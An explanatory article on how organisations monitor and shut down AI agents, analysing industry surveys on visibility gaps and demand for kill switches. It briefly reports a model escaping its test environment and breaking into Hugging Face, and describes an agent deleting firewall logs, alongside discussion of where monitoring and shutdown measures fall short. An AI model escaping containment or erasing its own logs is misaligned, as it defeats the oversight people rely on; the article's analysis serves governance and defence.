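# Organisational visibility over deployed AI systems and the demand for emergency shutdown

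## What it means to monitor and to stop an AI system

Organisational visibility over AI is how well a company or public body knows which AI systems it runs, what those systems can access and what they are doing. Emergency shutdown is the ability to halt such a system quickly when it goes wrong. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, many organisations report they cannot fully see what their AI systems do, and many managers say they want a "kill switch". Companies that sell monitoring or shutdown products paid for most of these surveys.

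Public debate on the subject grew in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had bypassed the restrictions of its test environment, reached the open internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdown two days after the disclosure.

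The phrase "kill switch" can mean anything from closing one program on one computer to withdrawing a model from all its users. "Monitoring" can also mean different things, from keeping a list of approved software to watching a live feed of every action. A manager who answers yes to a question about either may have any of these measures in mind.

### Deployers, developers and agents

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it built the system or bought it. A developer builds an AI model and usually runs it on its own servers for customers who connect over the internet. For example, a retailer that uses an AI assistant to handle complaints is a deployer, and the company whose language model writes the assistant's replies is a developer. Often a software vendor builds the assistant on the developer's model and sells it to the retailer. The Australian Signals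 Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses a similar division. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, and its advice on running agents is for vendors and "operators", who correspond roughly to deployers.

The division matters because neither party has all the information or all the controls. The retailer can tell a wrong refund from a right one, but it has to rely on the developer to switch off the servers, and the developer does not know the retailer's refund policy.

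An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. Older kinds of AI leave the action to a person. When a customer requests a refund, a predictive model scores the request for likely fraud and an employee decides what to do with the score, or a chatbot drafts a reply and an employee decides whether to send it. An agent reads the request, looks up the order, pays the money and writes to the customer. The consulting firm Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws the same contrast between conventional systems, which give people recommendations to act on, and agents, which make purchases, send messages or modify systems directly.

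An agent works in a loop in which ordinary software sends a goal and current information to a language model and the model returns a next step. The software carries out that step through a tool, such as a payment system, and sends the result back to the model, which returns another step. Some agents start on a trigger rather than a person's request, and some can create sub-agents for parts of a task. With a predictive model or a chatbot, the employee who reads the output serves as a check, even if nobody planned it. With an agent, the software carries out each step without that check unless the deployer adds one.

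### What an organisation has to be able to see

Visibility consists of five abilities: knowing that a system exists, knowing what it can access, watching it run, judging its output, and reconstructing its actions afterwards. An organisation may well have only some of them.

To know which AI systems it is using, an organisation needs an inventory that lists each system with its owner and access rights. One AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed found that the company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models, because teams had developed them without systematic tracking. Inventories also miss tools that employees adopt without approval, which security staff call shadow AI. Sub-agents can make even a careful inventory go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors therefore advise developers to compare their agent registry periodically with the agents actually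 running, and to deny access to any agent missing from it.

An agent's reach is the set of accounts, data and tools that it can use. To record it, an organisation needs to give the agent its own login, called an agent identity, and list the permissions attached to it. If an agent uses an employee's login, its actions look like the employee's. Agents also tend to have broader permissions than their job requires. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

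Observability, or watching an agent as it runs, requires a live record of its steps and an alarm for unusual ones. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular described one arrangement to IT Brew, in which the deployer routes the agent's calls to other software through a gateway and checks them for sudden spikes in the call rate, unusually large data pulls or repeated permission denials. This monitoring is limited because agents can work faster than people can follow, and the tools they call may act outside what the deployer monitors.

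Staff also can't judge the quality of an agent's work from a gateway. An agent that pays out wrong refunds may have valid permissions, a normal call rate and no error messages. To judge its output, the deployer needs a standard (here, the refund policy) and a way to check cases against it. Employees can review a sample, fixed rules can flag payments above a limit, or, as the agencies recommend, a second agent can check each new task against policy before the first one carries it out. A bought monitoring product probably helps least with this, because the standard comes from the deployer's own rules.

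Auditability, the ability to reconstruct an agent's actions afterwards, depends on logs of each instruction, tool call and change of permission, with the identity behind it. Agents have an advantage over human staff here because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers can design them to produce detailed records of their activities automatically. In practice the records are often long, repetitive and scattered over several systems. Replaying the event may not help either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on a second run. The agent must also be unable to alter its own logs. The agencies give the example of an agent with broad write access that installs security patches. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs.

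None of the five abilities requires knowing why the model chose a particular step. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as means of visibility, and treats the reasons for a model's choices as a separate matter, which it calls explainability. A deployer can stop an agent without an explanation of its behaviour, as long as the deployer knows which agent to stop.

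### Ways of stopping an agent, from one session to a whole model

The table sets out the main ways of stopping an agent in order of reach.

| Measure | Who can take it | What they must know first | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | The user, or the deployer's operations staff | Which session is at fault | Sub-agents, scheduled runs and instructions already sent elsewhere may continue |
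| Withdraw the agent's credentials | The deployer's access administrators, or the owner of the system that issued them | Every key, token and account that the agent uses | The agent keeps running, with any access that staff have missed |
| Isolate it from the network | The deployer's network staff, or the host of the machine | Where the agent runs and how it connects | Work on the isolated machine can continue, and outside systems still process what they have received |
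| Cut its link to the model | The deployer, by blocking the connection; the developer, by refusing the account's requests | Which model service the agent calls, including any backup | Commands already under way finish; other tools on the same link stop as well |
| Withdraw the model for everyone | The developer | Which model or version is at fault | Copies that others run independently continue |

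None of the measures in the table reverses what an agent has already done. If the agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, according to an opinion article in Gulf News. Changes to customer records also stay in place until someone corrects them. A dashboard that shows no activity may only mean that the agent has halted while connected services are still carrying out its earlier instructions, and restarting it at that point can cause the same problem again.

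Withdrawing credentials can stop one agent without affecting others if each has its own identity. If several agents share a key, cancelling it stops them all. A cancelled permission may also keep working for a while, because some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts and then rely on the stored approval. Issuing credentials that expire after a short time partly addresses this by limiting how long a forgotten agent can continue operating.

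Network isolation separates an agent from the outside systems it acts on, while cutting the link to the model leaves the agent's software running but with no source of next steps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August 2026 to be able to do both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A deployer that rents a finished agent running on a vendor's servers may have neither option. It can block the vendor's access to the deployer's systems, but it has to ask the vendor to cut the agent's other connections or its link to the model.

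Only the developer can withdraw a model for everyone, and withdrawal halts every service that relies on the model, including those working properly. It does not stop copies that other people run on their own machines. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells visibility over agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". A manager at an ordinary company who reports having a kill switch can therefore only mean one of the narrower measures.

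### Why the time before the stop usually costs more

For a malfunction that does damage at a steady rate, the cost follows from a simple relation:

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Time to detect is the period from the first wrong action until someone notices it. Time to decide is the period from then until a person with the authority orders a halt, and it includes working out which agent is responsible and what else depends on that agent. Time to stop is the period from the order until the wrong actions stop.

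A hypothetical retailer's agent starts issuing 10 wrong $50 refunds a minute, a loss of $500 a minute. Staff need 360 minutes to detect the error, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to stop the agent, so the retailer loses $200,000 over 400 minutes. A switch that stops the agent in 1 minute instead of 10 would save $4,500, while halving the detection time would save $90,000, twenty times as much.

These proportions depend on the numbers chosen. A firm that notices an error in two minutes but takes an hour to find the right key should spend its money on improving the switch. The loss also depends on the rate of refunds. If the retailer had limited the agent to 2 refunds a minute without human approval, the same 400 minutes would have cost $40,000. The relation is not useful for harm that happens all at once. An agent that deletes a database or sends a confidential file to the wrong person has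 done the damage before any alarm can go off, and only narrower permissions or a human approval step would have prevented it.

An organisation can shorten the time to decide by making the decision in advance. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that after a monitoring alert of the highest severity, relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The 30 minutes begin with the page, so the rule does not speed up detection. Other organisations may take far longer to pause. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or more to pause AI use if costs exceeded approved limits. Staff might well move faster in an emergency, since a budget overrun is less urgent than a malfunction. Still, at the hypothetical retailer's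 rate, each extra day of round-the-clock operation would cost $720,000.

In a blanket shutdown, a retailer turns off all of its agents at once, so it needs to know that something is wrong but not which agent is causing it. That can save most of the time to decide, worth at most $15,000 in the example. But all useful work also stops until staff have found the faulty agent and can restart the rest, so a blanket shutdown is worthwhile only if the lost work costs less than the harm avoided. It also does not shorten the time to detect, and if it relies on the inventory, it will miss any agent that nobody listed.

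### How widely organisations use agents

In August and September 2025, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people in 24 countries, from directors to top executives, who were directly involved in their companies' AI work. 23% said their organisation was making at least moderate use of agentic AI in its operations, and 74% expected it to be doing so within two years.

In the same survey, 21% said they had a mature model for governing agents. Deloitte says the rest lack capabilities such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. However, respondents rated themselves, and a company without a "mature" model may still keep good logs, so the result does not show that the other 79% cannot monitor their agents. Confidence in governance is also a poor guide to whether a company can monitor its AI. In Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing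 Risk* (2026), 96% of finance chiefs were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance framework, yet 43% named insufficient visibility into AI tools or use as one of the biggest challenges to building an effective one.

More recent figures suggest that large deployments remain uncommon. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of more than 500 US business and IT leaders, found that 15% had scaled, coordinated use of multiple agents across functions. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that another 42% were testing small numbers of agents and 43% were expanding their use when the survey ran between April and June. Those shares add up to 100% without counting any companies that have no agents, so they show how far adopters have got rather than how many companies have adopted agents. A later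 edition of the global survey, Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, covers 3,500 senior leaders and asks about AI in general. Of these leaders, 40% reported that they let AI carry out decisions or actions without human approval to at least a moderate degree, and 23% reported that accountability for a bad outcome remained unclear.

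## How many decision-makers want a kill switch

The main evidence on demand for a kill switch comes from TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security business, which sells software for monitoring and protecting AI systems. TrendAI commissioned the pollster Sapio Research to survey 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries, and published the results in a press release, *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (March 2026). About 40% of respondents supported introducing kill switches to turn off AI systems after a failure or misuse, and nearly half were unsure. TrendAI also reported that 31% lacked observability or auditability over AI agents.

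The 40% and the "nearly half" account for about nine in ten respondents, and TrendAI does not say whether the rest opposed kill switches. The results came out about four months before OpenAI disclosed that its model had broken into Hugging Face, so support may well be higher now.

TrendAI's press releases and the web page for its full report, *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026), do not give the question or the answer options, so it is unclear exactly what the 40% supported. "Introducing" a kill switch could mean installing one at the respondent's own company, or requiring every AI developer to build one, as some legislators propose. TrendAI also writes that "organizations" support the idea, but the answers came from individual managers, who may lack the authority or budget to buy a kill switch.

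Pressure to approve AI may be one reason managers want a kill switch. In the survey, 67% said they had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns, and one in seven called those concerns "extreme" but said competition and internal demand had overridden them. More than half (57%) said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it, and only 38% had a comprehensive AI policy. A manager who approves a system against their own judgement has good reason to want a way to turn it off. But TrendAI's releases do not show whether managers under pressure were more likely than others to support a kill switch.

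### How many of the "unsure" want a kill switch for some systems

TrendAI's results for India suggest that many of the "unsure" managers had a definite view. In the Indian release, carried by the trade publication NCN Online, 51% of IT respondents supported kill switches, and 48% of business respondents said it depended on the system's autonomy and the risk involved. *TrendAI flags rising AI adoption risks* (Agarwal, 2026) reports the same figures. A manager who gives the second answer may want a kill switch for an agent that pays refunds but see no need for one on a chatbot that drafts replies for staff to check, which is different from being unsure whether kill switches are a good idea.

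TrendAI appears to have counted this answer as uncertainty. In the Indian release, the 48% directly follows a statement that nearly half of respondents remain uncertain, and the word "similarly" links the two. If Sapio offered the same answer in every country, the global "nearly half" may consist largely of managers who want a kill switch for some systems. In that case, close to 90% of respondents would accept one in at least some circumstances. But TrendAI's global, Australian and Singaporean releases do not mention a conditional answer, and Sapio may have offered a separate "don't know".

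The difference affects TrendAI's conclusion that organisations are adopting autonomous AI without agreeing on how to keep control of it. If most of the "unsure" respondents meant that it depends on the system, managers largely agree that some AI systems need a kill switch but disagree about which ones. That answer would be reasonable, because the harm a shutdown avoids, relative to the work lost, varies between systems.

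In TrendAI's Australian release, 42% of the survey's business respondents said a human should always remain in the loop in AI-driven security operations. TrendAI presents this as further evidence of disagreement over control. But this result has a similar problem, because the word "always" excludes a manager who would let software block an obvious attack by itself and still want a person to approve anything more drastic.

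### Support in four countries

BusinessWorld's *PHL enterprises facing pressure to deploy AI despite risks, says study* gives national figures for the Philippines. Tech Touch Asia's *TrendAI* (2026), which reproduces the local press release, gives them for Singapore. The table compares both with the Australian, Indian and global results.

| Where | Support a kill switch | Unsure, or say it depends | Lack observability or auditability | Source |
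|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 65% | 33% unsure | 30% | BusinessWorld |
| Australia | "Up to 54%" | "Nearly half" unsure | No national figure | TrendAI |
| India | 51% of IT respondents | "Nearly half" uncertain; 48% of business respondents say it depends | No figure; named as a risk | NCN Online |
| Singapore | About four in ten | "Nearly half" unsure | 38% | Tech Touch Asia |
| All 23 countries | About 40% | "Nearly half" unsure | 31% | TrendAI |

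The Philippine result stands out most clearly, with support 25 points above the global figure. Sapio questioned 200 people there, as it did in India and Singapore. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The Australian and Indian figures are harder to compare with the rest. TrendAI reports support of "up to 54%" in Australia, which suggests that it picked the higher of two results, perhaps the one for IT respondents. If so, support among all Australian respondents was lower. The 54% is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly half of Australians were unsure, because together the two figures would leave almost nobody opposed. TrendAI probably copied the claim about unsure respondents from the global release. In India, the 51% covers only IT respondents, and TrendAI does not say how many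 business respondents supported a kill switch outright. TrendAI's New Zealand release repeats the Australian figures.

All four countries are at or above the global figure of 40%, so average support in the other 19 is probably somewhat below 40%. Anyone who quotes one of these national figures as typical of managers in general is likely to overstate demand.

Only the Philippines and Singapore have national figures on both visibility and support for a kill switch. The share lacking observability or auditability was larger in Singapore, but far fewer managers there supported a kill switch. If poor visibility were the main reason for wanting one, support should be higher in Singapore. Two countries are too few to rule that explanation out, and their managers may differ in many other ways.

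### Whether the 31% reported a gap or a worry

According to TrendAI, 31% of respondents "admit they lack" observability or auditability. The Indian release, however, lists lack of auditability among "key risks", alongside agents accessing sensitive data and the abuse of trusted agents. The 31% could be the share of managers who named poor observability as one of their worries about AI agents, which would not mean that their own organisations lack it.

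The survey's other results are compatible with this reading. Globally, 44% of respondents named agents' access to sensitive data as a risk, 36% named malicious prompts, and 33% named each of three others: a growing attack surface, abuse of trusted AI status and autonomous code deployment. These shares total well over 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose several risks, even though TrendAI calls the first one the "biggest". Lack of observability or auditability, at 31%, would fit next on this list.

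On the other hand, TrendAI uses the word "admit" in its global, Australian and Singaporean releases. These share most of their text, so the repetition is not independent confirmation, and the question remains open. The answer also depends on whether respondents had any agents to observe. Deloitte's surveys suggest that many companies still use few or none. A manager at such a company could say they worry about agents but could hardly report a gap in monitoring them.

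It is also unclear which respondents the 31% covers. The global release implies that it covers all of them, but in the Australian release TrendAI attributes the figure to business decision-makers worldwide. Business managers may know less than IT staff about how their company monitors its agents, so a figure for them alone could reflect what they have been told as much as what the company can do.

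Other figures differ between versions of the release. In the main version, 64% of respondents reported only moderate confidence in their understanding of the laws on AI, 48% expected agentic AI to improve cyber defence significantly in the short term, and 44% named agents' access to sensitive data as a risk. In the version that TrendAI published a day later through CIONET, a network for IT executives, these figures are 55%, 44% and 42%. The stated sample is 3,700 in both versions.

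TrendAI does not explain the changes. Some of the figures may cover all respondents and others only the business or IT group, whose answers could differ considerably. For example, BusinessWorld reports that 33% of IT respondents and 44% of business respondents worldwide felt highly prepared for the pace of AI adoption. The 67%, 40% and 31% figures are the same in both versions. But the Australian release shows that a figure can stay the same while the group it describes changes, so all three are best treated as approximate.

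Some press reports make the results sound more definite than they are. IT Brief UK states as fact that 31% of organisations lack observability or auditability over AI agents. ITdaily's *Organizations ignore AI risks due to rapid deployment without governance* reports that 31% have no visibility into these systems, which overstates the result because a company without observability may still keep complete logs. ITdaily also calls the "unsure" respondents hesitant, which makes them sound closer to opposing a kill switch than the Indian results suggest.

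TrendAI has a commercial interest in the visibility figure. According to the reseller Insight (2026), the full report's recommendations include deeper visibility and a unified security platform, and TrendAI sells such a platform. Sharda Tickoo, who heads TrendAI's business in India and neighbouring countries, told Agarwal that enterprises lack visibility and that gaining it would lead them to consolidate their security products.

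### How many respondents both want a kill switch and lack observability

Placed side by side, the 40% and the 31% suggest that managers want to be able to shut down systems that they cannot see. Two totals cannot establish this, because they do not reveal how many people belong to both groups. They only set limits on the overlap:

largest overlap = the smaller of the two shares

smallest overlap = the sum of the two shares − 100%, or zero if the result is negative

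Taken at face value, the figures mean that 1,480 of the 3,700 respondents (40%) want a kill switch and 1,147 (31%) lack observability or auditability. The share who belong to both groups could be anywhere from 0 to 31%. It would be 31% if everyone who lacks observability or auditability also wants a kill switch. It could be 0 because the two groups total only 2,627 people, fewer than the number surveyed. If the two answers were independent, the overlap would be about 12% (40% of 31%).

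These limits depend on how the results are read. If the "unsure" are really conditional supporters and make up 48% of the global sample, the same share as among Indian business respondents, then 88% want a kill switch for at least some systems, and at least 19% must both want one and lack observability or auditability. On this reading there is a sizeable mismatch, though some of the people in it may want a switch only for systems they can already see.

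If the 31% covers only business respondents, the possible range for the overlap is wider. TrendAI would then have reported nothing about observability among IT respondents, so if they made up half the sample, up to 40% of the whole sample could belong to both groups. And if the 31% measures concern about visibility, the managers in the overlap are worried about visibility and want a kill switch, so there would be no mismatch.

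By the same arithmetic, at least 7% of respondents, or about 260 people, had both felt pressure to approve AI and supported a kill switch, because the two shares (67% and 40%) add up to 107%. The overlap does not show that the pressure led them to support a switch, because shares this large would overlap even if the two were unrelated.

The mismatch cannot be measured from TrendAI's releases because they do not include a cross-tabulation, a table that counts how people who gave one answer responded to another question. The table would also have to separate respondents who lack observability from those who only worry about it, or its counts would be no easier to interpret than the totals.

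### What Avanade and IBM found about the demand for control

A survey for the technology consultancy Avanade does include a cross-tabulated result, although for a different pair of questions. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, the pollster Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Of these, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same share said AI initiatives needed faster authorisation for the company to stay competitive. Among those who said this, 91% wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

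The cross-tabulation shows that about 79% of respondents wanted both faster authorisation and better control (91% of the 87% who wanted faster authorisation). From the totals alone, that share could have been anywhere from 74% to 87%. About 8% of all respondents wanted better control but not faster authorisation, which is roughly 60% of the 13% who did not want faster authorisation. Managers who wanted faster authorisation were therefore more likely to want better control, perhaps because a slow or unclear approval process held them up.

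Avanade's 87% is more than twice TrendAI's 40%, but it comes from a much broader question. A manager who only wants quicker approvals can agree that the company needs a better way to "approve, monitor and control" AI, and few managers would say their controls need no improvement. Help Net Security mentions no question about shutting AI systems down. The result shows widespread dissatisfaction with how companies oversee AI, but not how many managers would choose a kill switch.

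At companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% of managers wanted a better approach, compared with 70% at larger companies. The larger companies may already have stronger controls, or their managers may be further from the teams that run the AI.

The other results help to explain the dissatisfaction. Vanson Bourne asked the managers about five categories of AI. In each category, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59%. Of the managers, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision, and 31% reported that unapproved tools were in use.

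Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. This figure does not show how many could no longer see what their AI was doing, because it would also include any company that could monitor its agents but had lost track of their permissions.

Managers seemed willing to give up some speed for control. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of them, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. This preference is somewhat at odds with the 87% who wanted faster authorisation, unless most of them wanted a quicker process with the same safeguards.

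IBM, which sells AI governance software, surveyed more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports that 29% named the ability to halt agent activity immediately across the enterprise. Similar shares named legal or contractual rules on vendors' liability for agent failures (33%), set thresholds for escalating a decision to a human (32%), and real-time monitoring and audit trails (30%).

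TechRadar does not make clear whether the leaders already had these measures or wanted them. The list follows a remark that "there is still work to be done" and opens with the phrase "building out", which suggests that companies want or plan the measures. If so, only 29% put an emergency halt among their priorities, compared with 40% in TrendAI's survey. The two figures are not strictly comparable. IBM's leaders may have had to choose from a list, and a leader who wants to be able to stop one faulty agent might not choose a halt "across the enterprise", which would shut down every agent.

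If the leaders were instead describing measures already in place, then 29% can halt all their agents at once, and the survey does not measure demand for a kill switch. Many of the other 71% could want one.

In IBM's survey, 80% of respondents said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, with "incident" covering anything from a mistaken decision to a security breach. Only 40% of those organisations said they would change their AI governance in response. Although 75% of respondents expected agents to make some decisions autonomously by 2027, only 37% believed their governance could scale with the use of agents.

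## How many organisations say they can see what their AI systems do

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations that lack visibility over their AI ranges from 18% to 92%. The range is wide mainly because the surveys set different standards. Few respondents say their organisation has no way to detect unapproved AI, about half say it lacks broad coverage, and most say it cannot see everything. Nearly all the sponsors sell software or advice that would help fix the problem they report.

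### Knowing which AI systems exist

The most basic gap is being unable to find AI that nobody approved. The accounting and consulting firm EY, which advises companies on AI governance, surveyed 202 senior AI executives at US public companies valued at more than $1 billion and announced the results in September (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents said their company could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems.

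The other 74% may still miss many unauthorised agents, because a company that finds only some of them can truthfully say it can detect them. A written policy does not help much either. Of all respondents, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 24% had one but no way to detect an agent that broke it. Nearly half (47%) also said their company had bypassed its governance to meet a deployment deadline, which is one way an agent can start work without being recorded.

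AvePoint, which sells software for managing company data, asked an easier question and got a lower figure. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* reports that in AvePoint's survey of 750 enterprise leaders, 17.6% said their organisation could not detect whether employees were using unsanctioned AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. A company can meet this standard without finding each tool or knowing who owns it. It only has to know that employees are using such tools, and a record of visits to chatbot websites may be enough.

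The share of organisations that fall short is higher when the standard is a reliable list of agents. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and the software they connect to. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47% lacked a reliable agent inventory. This survey is separate from EY's, although the samples are the same size.

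Okta, which sells software for managing logins, asked about a stricter standard still, whether organisations could identify all the AI agents in their environment. For its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives rated statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Of these, 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. Asked about barriers to securing AI, 48% of all respondents and 74% of those in the US named a lack of visibility into AI identities, the logins and credentials that AI systems use. But Americans made up only 14% of the sample, about 43 people, while a third of respondents were in the UK, where companies reported the most advanced governance. A sample with more Americans might well have been less confident.

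The highest estimate comes from the 2026 *CISO AI Risk Report*, by the publisher Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, another seller of identity software. They surveyed 235 security and IT chiefs at large companies in the US and the UK. The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds* reports that 92% lacked full oversight of their AI identities. Dataconomy reports that the same share lacked "full visibility". A company with a single unlisted login lacks full visibility, so the 92% includes companies with small gaps as well as those that can see almost nothing. Three-quarters of respondents had found unapproved AI tools in their systems.

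#### Confidence in visibility, and unknown agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 68% were confident in their ability to monitor agents, but 82% had discovered agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. So at least half of the respondents (68% + 82% − 100%) were confident and had also found an unknown agent.

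This is less contradictory than it looks. A company that searches for agents will find more of them than a company that never looks, and some respondents may have been confident because they had just finished a search. Still, the result suggests that companies confident in their visibility rarely have a complete inventory.

Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by bought software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had made themselves (40%). Staff can create an agent in these places without buying anything, so a check of purchases would miss it. Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and an agent that nobody retires can keep its credentials long after its owner has forgotten it.

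Some employees also knowingly hide their use of AI. Help Net Security reports that, in Avanade's survey, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading business information to an AI app while understanding the security implications. The manager added that blocking access doesn't work. Okta similarly warns that blocking alone leads employees to hide unapproved use even more, although blocking was the most common response among the security chiefs it surveyed (35%).

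### Knowing what agents can reach

SailPoint, which also sells identity software, earlier surveyed 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities. TechRadar's *Love and hate* reports that 54% said they were fully aware of the data their agents could access. TechRadar describes the rest as "in the dark", which is too strong, because they may still know about most of the data.

Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) gives a similar figure from the same survey, with 52% of companies able to track and audit all the data that their agents used or shared. IT departments were the best informed about agents' access to data, at 71%, compared with 47% for compliance teams, 39% for legal teams and 34% for executives. The respondents worked in IT, so they may have overstated their own department's knowledge. But if the ranking is right, a survey of executives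 reaches the least informed of these four groups.

Okta's results from about a year later look similar, with 46% of security chiefs saying they could centrally control what their agents access and 45% saying they could authorise what individual agents do. But a company may know an agent's permissions without being able to change them centrally, so these figures on control don't show whether knowledge of agents' access has improved since SailPoint's survey.

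Even with a full list of an agent's permissions, staff need to know which actions the agent took. In another survey from January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance questioned 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

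The way organisations set up logins for agents probably explains much of this. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations ran agents on shared or generic accounts, and 31% let them operate under an employee's identity. Only 36% gave an agent its own identity. Many organisations combined these methods, so even the 36% may have had other agents on shared accounts. Of the same respondents, 57% had moderate or high confidence that agents had appropriate permissions, yet 74% said agents often receive more access than they need. A third (33%) did not know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials.

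### Watching agents run

The Harris Poll surveyed 600 chief information officers (CIOs) at large companies in December 2025 and January 2026 for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. *UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 23% of the UK CIOs said they could monitor all of their organisation's agents in real time, while 92% said agents were already part of business-critical workflows. The survey included only 75 UK CIOs, so the 23% represents about 17 people. A random sample of 75 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

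Together, the two answers mean that at least 69% of the UK group had agents in critical workflows and could not monitor every agent live. The unmonitored agents were not necessarily the critical ones. A CIO might sensibly monitor an agent that approves payments but not one that summarises meetings. In the same group, 84% of CIOs said gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed AI projects or kept them from reaching production.

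#### Gravitee's share of agents

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, had Opinion Matters survey 750 technology executives in the US and the UK in December 2025. Gravitee (2026) reports that 47% of the agents at large companies were "not actively monitored and not secured". This is a share of agents, so it does not show how many companies fail to monitor them.

If nine companies each monitor all 10 of their agents and a tenth monitors none of its 80, then 80 of the 170 agents, or 47%, run unmonitored, although only one company in ten has any unmonitored agents. If every company instead monitored about half of its agents, roughly the same share would run unmonitored, but no company could see all of its agents.

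Some press coverage gives a higher figure. Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* puts the unmonitored share at more than half and quotes the company's head, David Shipley, who refers to 53% and thinks the true share is higher. The 53% is probably the monitored share, mistaken for the unmonitored one. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) gives unmonitored shares for five sectors, from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing. Their simple average is 47%, which would leave 53% monitored.

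Gravitee's count of unmonitored agents is also slightly too high. Gravitee estimates that large companies run 3 million agents and that more than 1.5 million of them are ungoverned, but 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million. Gravitee's release appeared again on the trade site CIO Dive in July 2026, which makes the December figures look more recent than they are.

#### Live monitoring and "complete control"

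A later and much larger survey by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics produced a more favourable result. In July and August 2026, they questioned 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries, all at organisations that use AI agents. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, 2026) reports that 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. This is more than double Dataiku's 23%, but a company that monitors 60% of its agents would count towards EY's figure and not Dataiku's. EY's respondents were also nearly all top executives, the group rated least informed in SailPoint's survey.

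Only 6% of organisations in EY's survey had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. So at least 46% monitored most of their agents live but lacked broad detection, broad recovery or both. Such an organisation might have a live feed with no alarm for unusual actions, or an alarm but no way to repair the damage.

According to The Daily Star, 95% of respondents in the *CISO AI Risk Report* doubted they could detect malicious activity by an AI agent, and 25% used monitoring controls built specifically for AI.

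Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, asked IT managers about control instead. Developments Today's *The agent boom is becoming a management problem* reports that 23% said they had complete control over the agents in their organisation. The article notes that this is a demanding standard, since it implies knowing where agents run and who approved them, and being able to reverse what they do. Almost none of the respondents could undo an agent's unintended actions. Some of the 77% without complete control may therefore still monitor their agents well.

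In the same survey, 81% said that manually auditing and monitoring their agents took more time than the agents were supposed to save. If that is accurate, many organisations do monitor their agents, but lose the time they hoped to gain. Managers would also have a reason to stop checking low-risk agents, so whether an organisation monitors every agent would be a poor measure of how well it manages them.

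### Judging whether the output is right

Far fewer surveys cover whether an organisation can tell good output from bad. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 professionals in 2026 and found that 87% called AI monitoring a priority, but 56% could not measure indicators such as the quality of responses. An organisation that cannot measure these indicators may still have complete logs and a live feed of every agent.

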